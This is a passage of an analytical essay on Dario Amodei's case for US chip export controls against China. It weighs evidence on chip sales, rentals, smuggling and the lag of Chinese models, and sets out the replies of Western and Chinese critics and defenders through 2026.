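The United States did not follow Amodei's advice for long. The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, as Amodei had wanted, but allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In May 2025 it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Later that year it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100. Amodei protested in January 2026, comparing the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

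For months, few of these chips reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The United States had allowed the sales. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But China refused most deliveries. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise explained in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing preferred to build up demand for Chinese chips.

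The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each company could receive up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. Amodei had valued 50,000 chips of this generation at about $1 billion, or about $20,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 120,000 chips, far fewer than the millions he was worried about.

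Rented chips may have mattered much more. Chinese companies can rent American chips in data centers abroad and use them over the internet, a route Amodei did not consider in his essay. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and banned from China. An export lawyer it quotes thinks the training may have happened in foreign data centers. Technopolis News is a small outlet and does not describe the signs, so its report is weak evidence about any particular model.

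There is better evidence that the rental business was large. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing to Chinese-owned companies. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year. Some of the lost customers will not be Chinese, but a large fraction of that sum would still exceed the $10 billion that Amodei thought smugglers would find hard to hide, and companies renting chips openly did not need to hide anything.

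Schneider had asked Amodei about this route in February 2025. Amodei was "less immediately concerned" about it because the United States could cut off access at any time, though he thought it would have to stop eventually. He also saw that waiting had a flaw, because a company keeps any model it has trained on rented chips. The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, well into the period he considered decisive.

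Smuggling also continued, but its scale is uncertain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips that centers on the Singapore company Megaspeed. A case like this confirms that chips get past the controls, but it doesn't provide a reliable total for the chips in China.

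Chinese chips have gained market share in China. James describes them as cornering the market, but American chips can barely enter it, so a large share is weak evidence of how many chips Huawei makes or how good they are. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Chips were still scarce in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that within three days demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity and it had stopped taking new subscribers. So far Amodei has been right that Chinese chips would not replace Nvidia's quickly. If the reports about Blackwell chips are correct, they support him too, since Chinese companies would have little reason to go abroad for American chips if Huawei's were as good and as plentiful.

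### How far behind are Chinese models?

A chip shortage matters to Amodei's argument only if it keeps Chinese models behind. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which gives a rough idea of China's position because the best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index that makes scores comparable over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

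Raschka's figures also show the lag at release falling, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Release-day figures understate the typical lag, because a new model is always closest to the frontier on the day it appears and falls further behind until the next one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* avoids this problem by giving average lags, which were about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. By that measure, Chinese developers were keeping pace with the Americans without catching up.

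The lag is longer for some important abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, which has obvious military uses. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

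Public tests may overstate how good open-weight models are, because developers can prepare for them. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. This fits Amodei's prediction that the period when many companies could build good reasoning models would soon end. Raschka's index does not show the same pattern, because K3.1 Pro came closer on it than R1 did.

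These figures cover only publicly available models. Raschka notes that the American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the leading companies do have stronger unreleased models. China's real lag is therefore probably longer than three months, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

Distillation makes the figures harder to interpret. If Chinese developers distill American models, they can stay close behind with fewer chips, so the lag is a weaker measure of what they could do alone. The evidence that R1 was distilled is weak. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model was trained on web text that included AI-written material. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not rule distillation out, but he told Scientific American that other laboratories'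 attempts to reproduce R1 suggested the method worked without it.

The dispute sharpened in 2026. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes two quiet months for Chinese AI after Kimi K3, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released new flagship models. American companies had just strengthened their defenses against distillation, and many people took the silence as proof that Chinese developers had depended on it. 佘 offers K3.1 Pro as the counterexample, since Moonshot improved its model despite the new defenses. Moonshot also attributed K3's gains to original changes in the model's design. But a company can invent a better design and still train it partly on a rival's answers. K3.1 Pro shows that the defenses did not stop Chinese progress, but it does not show how much distillation had contributed before.

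We therefore can't tell from the record what strict controls would have achieved. Washington permitted sales that Amodei wanted banned and left the rental route open until November 2026, so a tighter policy might have left Chinese models further behind. We also don't know how far behind they would be with no controls. Still, the engineer's prediction that China "won't be blocked" has so far come true under the controls the United States adopted.

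The measured lead is also much shorter than the two-year safety buffer Amodei hoped for. If American developers with a three-month lead spent six months on safety work, as he had in mind, they would end up three months behind, unless their unreleased models are much further ahead than the public ones.

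## What did Western critics and defenders say?

Thomas Wolf, co-founder and chief science officer of Hugging Face, whose website hosts open-weight models for anyone to download, wrote one of the most detailed Western replies to Amodei's essay. Wolf admired Anthropic and normally used Claude for complex programming, but he called the essay "quite painful to read" in a post that the podcast A-OK read aloud as *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*.

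### Private tests and a public model

Wolf thought the first half of the essay read like a long attempt to show that closed models were still well ahead of DeepSeek's, based mostly on tests Anthropic had not published. Amodei granted that V3 came close to the best American models and beat them on a few narrow tasks, but he put it a factor of 2 behind on the scaling curve. Wolf did not see how Amodei reached that figure. He also disliked the comparison between DeepSeek's exact, published training cost and Anthropic's vague "few $10M's".

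Amodei's verdict that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best" depends on that factor of 2, which he introduced with a casual "let's say". It reflects a judgement about quality that outsiders could not fully check. Without it, his trend implies that V3 should be at most 4 times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was more than 5 times cheaper, which would put DeepSeek ahead of the trend. Wolf was less fair when he said Amodei had dismissed all of DeepSeek's efficiency gains as old discoveries, because Amodei left open whether American companies had already made them.

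The second half of the essay frustrated Wolf more. If DeepSeek and Anthropic had both kept their models closed, he wrote, it might have made sense to talk about an arms race. But any company in the world could download R1 and run it without sending data to China. Developers had already put several hundred adapted versions on Hugging Face, and Wolf's company was trying to reproduce the parts of R1's training that DeepSeek had not released. He also thought open models were safer in an outage, because they can run at many providers or on a user's own machine. As people come to depend on AI, he argued, an outage at a single provider could do far more damage than the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers around the world in 2024.

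The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also praised R1's openness, calling the model "a profound gift to the world" in a post quoted in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He also called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", comparing AI development to the space race.

Amodei answered the argument from openness in his ChinaTalk interview, where he called the availability of a model's weights mostly a "red herring". He said he would have written almost the same essay if DeepSeek had only offered R1 as an online service, because his concern was that a Chinese company had built a strong model and might build much stronger ones with more chips. Even commercially, he thought a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90% of its importance as a competitor. He added that companies that release their weights at first often stop once they need to make a profit.

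Amodei is right that downloading R1 doesn't give anyone the chips to train its successor, and DeepSeek could keep that successor to itself. But Wolf's objection shows that the danger Amodei described depends largely on Chinese developers no longer releasing their best work. China would find it much harder to build a commanding lead with models that its rivals can download and run on their own, more plentiful chips. Nearly two years after the essay, Chinese developers were still releasing very strong models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro.

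On February 6, 2025, the Global Times reported a video in which Zhou Hongyi of 360 cited Wolf's post to criticize the American agencies, including NASA and the Pentagon, that had banned DeepSeek. The newspaper quoted Wolf's passage on the arms race but left out Anthropic, Amodei and the essay Wolf was answering. Wolf had imagined both Anthropic's and DeepSeek's models being closed, but the Global Times version mentioned only DeepSeek's. It also attributed to Zhou a call to look beyond national pride and think globally about AI, which closely follows the end of Wolf's post.

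The argument works less well against Zhou's target than against Wolf's. Zhou said that DeepSeek, as an open-source model, does not transmit data to China. That is true of a copy running on someone else's computers, but people who use DeepSeek's own app send their questions to the company. An agency can reasonably ban the app and still accept everything Wolf said about the weights.

### Are there only two possible worlds?

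Other critics objected to the choice Amodei offered. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described it as one between an all-powerful American AI and an all-powerful Chinese one. The writer would reluctantly pick the American "dystopia" but asked why keeping AI out of weapons was not an option. The United States was also putting AI to military use. OpenAI had a partnership with the defense company Anduril, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were competing for military contracts. The writer suggested restraining American companies first.

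*Why we (don't) need export control* (2025), an article on Hugging Face's community pages, added that Anthropic itself had opened its models to American defense users in November 2024 through a deal with the software company Palantir. It called the two worlds a well-known debating device that forces an audience to pick a side. It proposed instead a world with many centers of AI research, where scientists everywhere could inspect open models and correct their faults. It also warned that the United States might use the same controls against a European company that threatened its lead.

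Amodei justified the controls by the danger of authoritarian government, which would not apply to Europe. But the fear had some basis, since American chip rules already applied beyond authoritarian states. CSIS noted that the AI Diffusion Rule, published two weeks before the essay, had put Singapore in a second tier of countries.

The point about American military AI does not refute Amodei, who openly hoped that AI would extend American military pre-eminence. He argued that China could probably direct more resources to military uses of AI, not that only China would use it for war. But the point does show how much he was asking readers outside the United States to trust Washington.

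Amodei had also considered agreements between the United States and China, though he did not discuss them in the essay. He told ChinaTalk that such agreements might make things "10% safer", which he thought worth having. He said two competing superpowers would pause only if they saw very strong evidence that AI threatened them both, and he did not think such evidence existed yet. He told people who wanted a pause that producing this evidence should be their "number one task".

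A year later, Anthropic showed some of the restraint 404 Media had asked for. According to Axios, its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 was about whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept its limits and lost its federal business. This makes it harder to accuse Amodei of objecting only to China's military AI, but one company's refusal doesn't bind its government or its competitors.

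Ben Norton, an American journalist who lives in China and edits the website Geopolitical Economy Report, thought the whole argument was a defense of monopoly. He linked Amodei's "unipolar world" to the investor Peter Thiel's 2014 claim that "competition is for losers" and noted that Anthropic's main investors were Amazon and Google. He also cited President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who said in 2021 that Washington wanted "to slow down China's rate of innovation".

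Thiel's opinions are weak evidence of Amodei's, and Norton added the word "monopoly" in his summary of the January 6 article, whose quoted passages are about leadership and advantage. Amodei expected several American companies to have millions of chips and to compete with one another. But "monopoly" describes the unipolar world fairly accurately at the level of countries. Amodei insisted that the controls were "not a way to duck the competition", because American companies would still need better models, but competition is limited when one side can't buy the main equipment.

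### Did scarcity make DeepSeek better?

Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a policy case against the controls on the same day as the essay, so neither responds to the other. Brookings argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. American companies with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them efficiently, whereas DeepSeek's engineers had to find cheaper ways to train. Once China makes its own leading chips, which Brookings considered inevitable, it will have both the hardware and the better methods. The controls also reduce American companies' foreign sales. Brookings preferred that the United States "outrun the competition" through domestic investment and light regulation.

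Brookings disclosed that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were among its donors. It pointed out that Chinese companies can rent computing in other countries, which Amodei's essay did not mention. A week after the essay, Amodei told ChinaTalk that the AI Diffusion Rule limited such access, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made a similar point about necessity and invention. In *AI Geopolitics debate!*, he called the essay defensive but far more substantive than Sam Altman's response to DeepSeek. He agreed that American companies would soon have achieved the same cost reductions, but doubted that advanced AI would require millions of chips. Because a human brain runs on about 20 watts, he thought the best algorithm might need only hundreds of chips or even dozens. He also called 2026 and 2027 "made up dates" and offered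 Amodei a $100,000 bet that AI would not be smarter than almost all humans by the end of 2027.

If Marcus is right about the chips, the controls are pointless, because DeepSeek alone reportedly had far more than it would need. But a large stock of chips might still be useful with a more efficient algorithm. By Amodei's argument about the scaling curve, whoever had more chips would use the same algorithm to build something better, or run many more copies of it. The bet concerns only the date and has another year to run.

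CSIS gave the fullest outside defense of the controls. It agreed with critics that DeepSeek had concentrated on methods that suited the H800's slow connections, but gave three reasons why this did not discredit the controls. First, every leading AI company was already trying to become more efficient, and DeepSeek's parent company had been obsessed with efficiency before the controls existed. Second, China might have done even better with more chips. Its leading firms had spent nearly as much on data centers as American ones before the controls, and CSIS thought China might already have been ahead without the controls. Third, Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each one it sold to China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere, usually an American one.

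The last reason directly answers the worry about lost sales, at least during the shortage. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a ban changes who buys them more than how many it sells. This answer weakens if supply catches up with demand, and it doesn't address Brookings' longer-term concern that China will build its own chip industry. On that concern, defenders could later cite a forecast in Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper that Huawei's total computing capacity would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, as reported by The Decoder.

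CSIS also blamed part of DeepSeek's success on how Washington had written the first rules. Officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a legal chip for China. They did not know that Nvidia could make its finished A100 chips, an older model than the H100, comply by blowing tiny fuses to slow their connections. The H800 needed only a minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rules until October 2023. Over roughly that year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, not all of it for AI chips.

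DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence about strict controls than Brookings suggested, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it could buy legally. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, did not see scarcity as a benefit. He said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, so their efficiency gains first had to make up for that handicap. CSIS was still more cautious than Amodei about the controls. It thought they could "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts, and only if Washington prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei from offering a good alternative to Nvidia.

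### The 2026 letter on open-weight models

The argument about openness resumed in July 2026, after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On July 24 a group of technology companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely.

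The letter repeated several of Wolf's arguments. It said that open models let organizations control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier, whereas a few closed models create "single points of failure". The signatories admitted that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need tools as good as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in a model they can inspect. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting legal action against unlawful copying. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3, among them Hugging Face and Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

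Google and OpenAI, which also sell closed models, held back at first but signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, also noted that Anthropic had not signed.

Amodei replied on July 27 in a post on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He admitted that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, but said it would not stop the Chinese government from secretly building a powerful model for its army. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests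 for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He did not accept that openness generally favors defenders. He feared that in biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests to settle such questions before a model is released.

This is consistent with what he told ChinaTalk in 2025, that he did not want China to get a very powerful model through theft or open release. It is also less reassuring to supporters of open models than the denial alone. If regulators could block a model that failed the tests, they could keep its weights from the public without banning open models as a category. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so cutting their developers off from chips and from American models' outputs would probably make future releases weaker. The denial can still be true, because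 a person could oppose a ban, as Amodei does, and still favor policies that would leave the world with fewer strong open models.

### Shared arguments and different aims

Amodei's critics in China and the West often made the same arguments independently. Like Brookings, the Chinese engineer whose rebuttal spread on WeChat thought China would eventually get around the controls. Marcus observed that the controls would help Amodei's company, which was also the main charge in the "hostile" essay that GenAI Assembling published.

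Chinese media also borrowed directly from Western critics, as Zhou's use of Wolf shows, and they kept doing so. In September 2026 Amodei published a new essay on slowing AI development. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported that he thought an extra year or two for safety research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He also wanted measures against China that would widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

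The Global Times replied with an article that People's Daily Online also ran as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Besides Chinese experts, it cited the BBC and the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. It also said The Atlantic had "raised similar questions", though the words it quoted only describe what skeptics would say about the essay.

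CSIS, in turn, defended the controls by citing Liang's complaint about chip bans and the view of Li Guojie, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, that computing power remained a "necessary condition" for progress in AI. These statements carry extra weight because neither speaker had an obvious wish to help the American case. For the same reason, Wolf's criticism was more useful to Zhou than another Chinese executive's would have been.

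The September essay also drew similar objections in both countries. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation on slowing AI while trying to hold China back. In the United States, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that America could not stop while China continued, but asked how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which a measure that one country considers defensive looks threatening to another, which then arms itself faster. Amodei hoped a lead would give American developers time to be careful, but China might take more risks to close a lead it feared.

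The critics differ most about who should lead. Brookings wanted the United States to stay ahead by better means. The writer at 404 Media preferred American dominance if forced to choose, and *Why we (don't) need export control* describes China's human rights record as much worse than America's. Norton, unlike the other Western critics, objected to the American aim itself, as many of the Chinese critics did. Wolf wrote in 2025 that open source "knows no border", which Zhou could easily turn against Washington. The letter that Wolf's company signed the following year would have been less useful to Zhou, because it defends open models as a way for the United States to lead.
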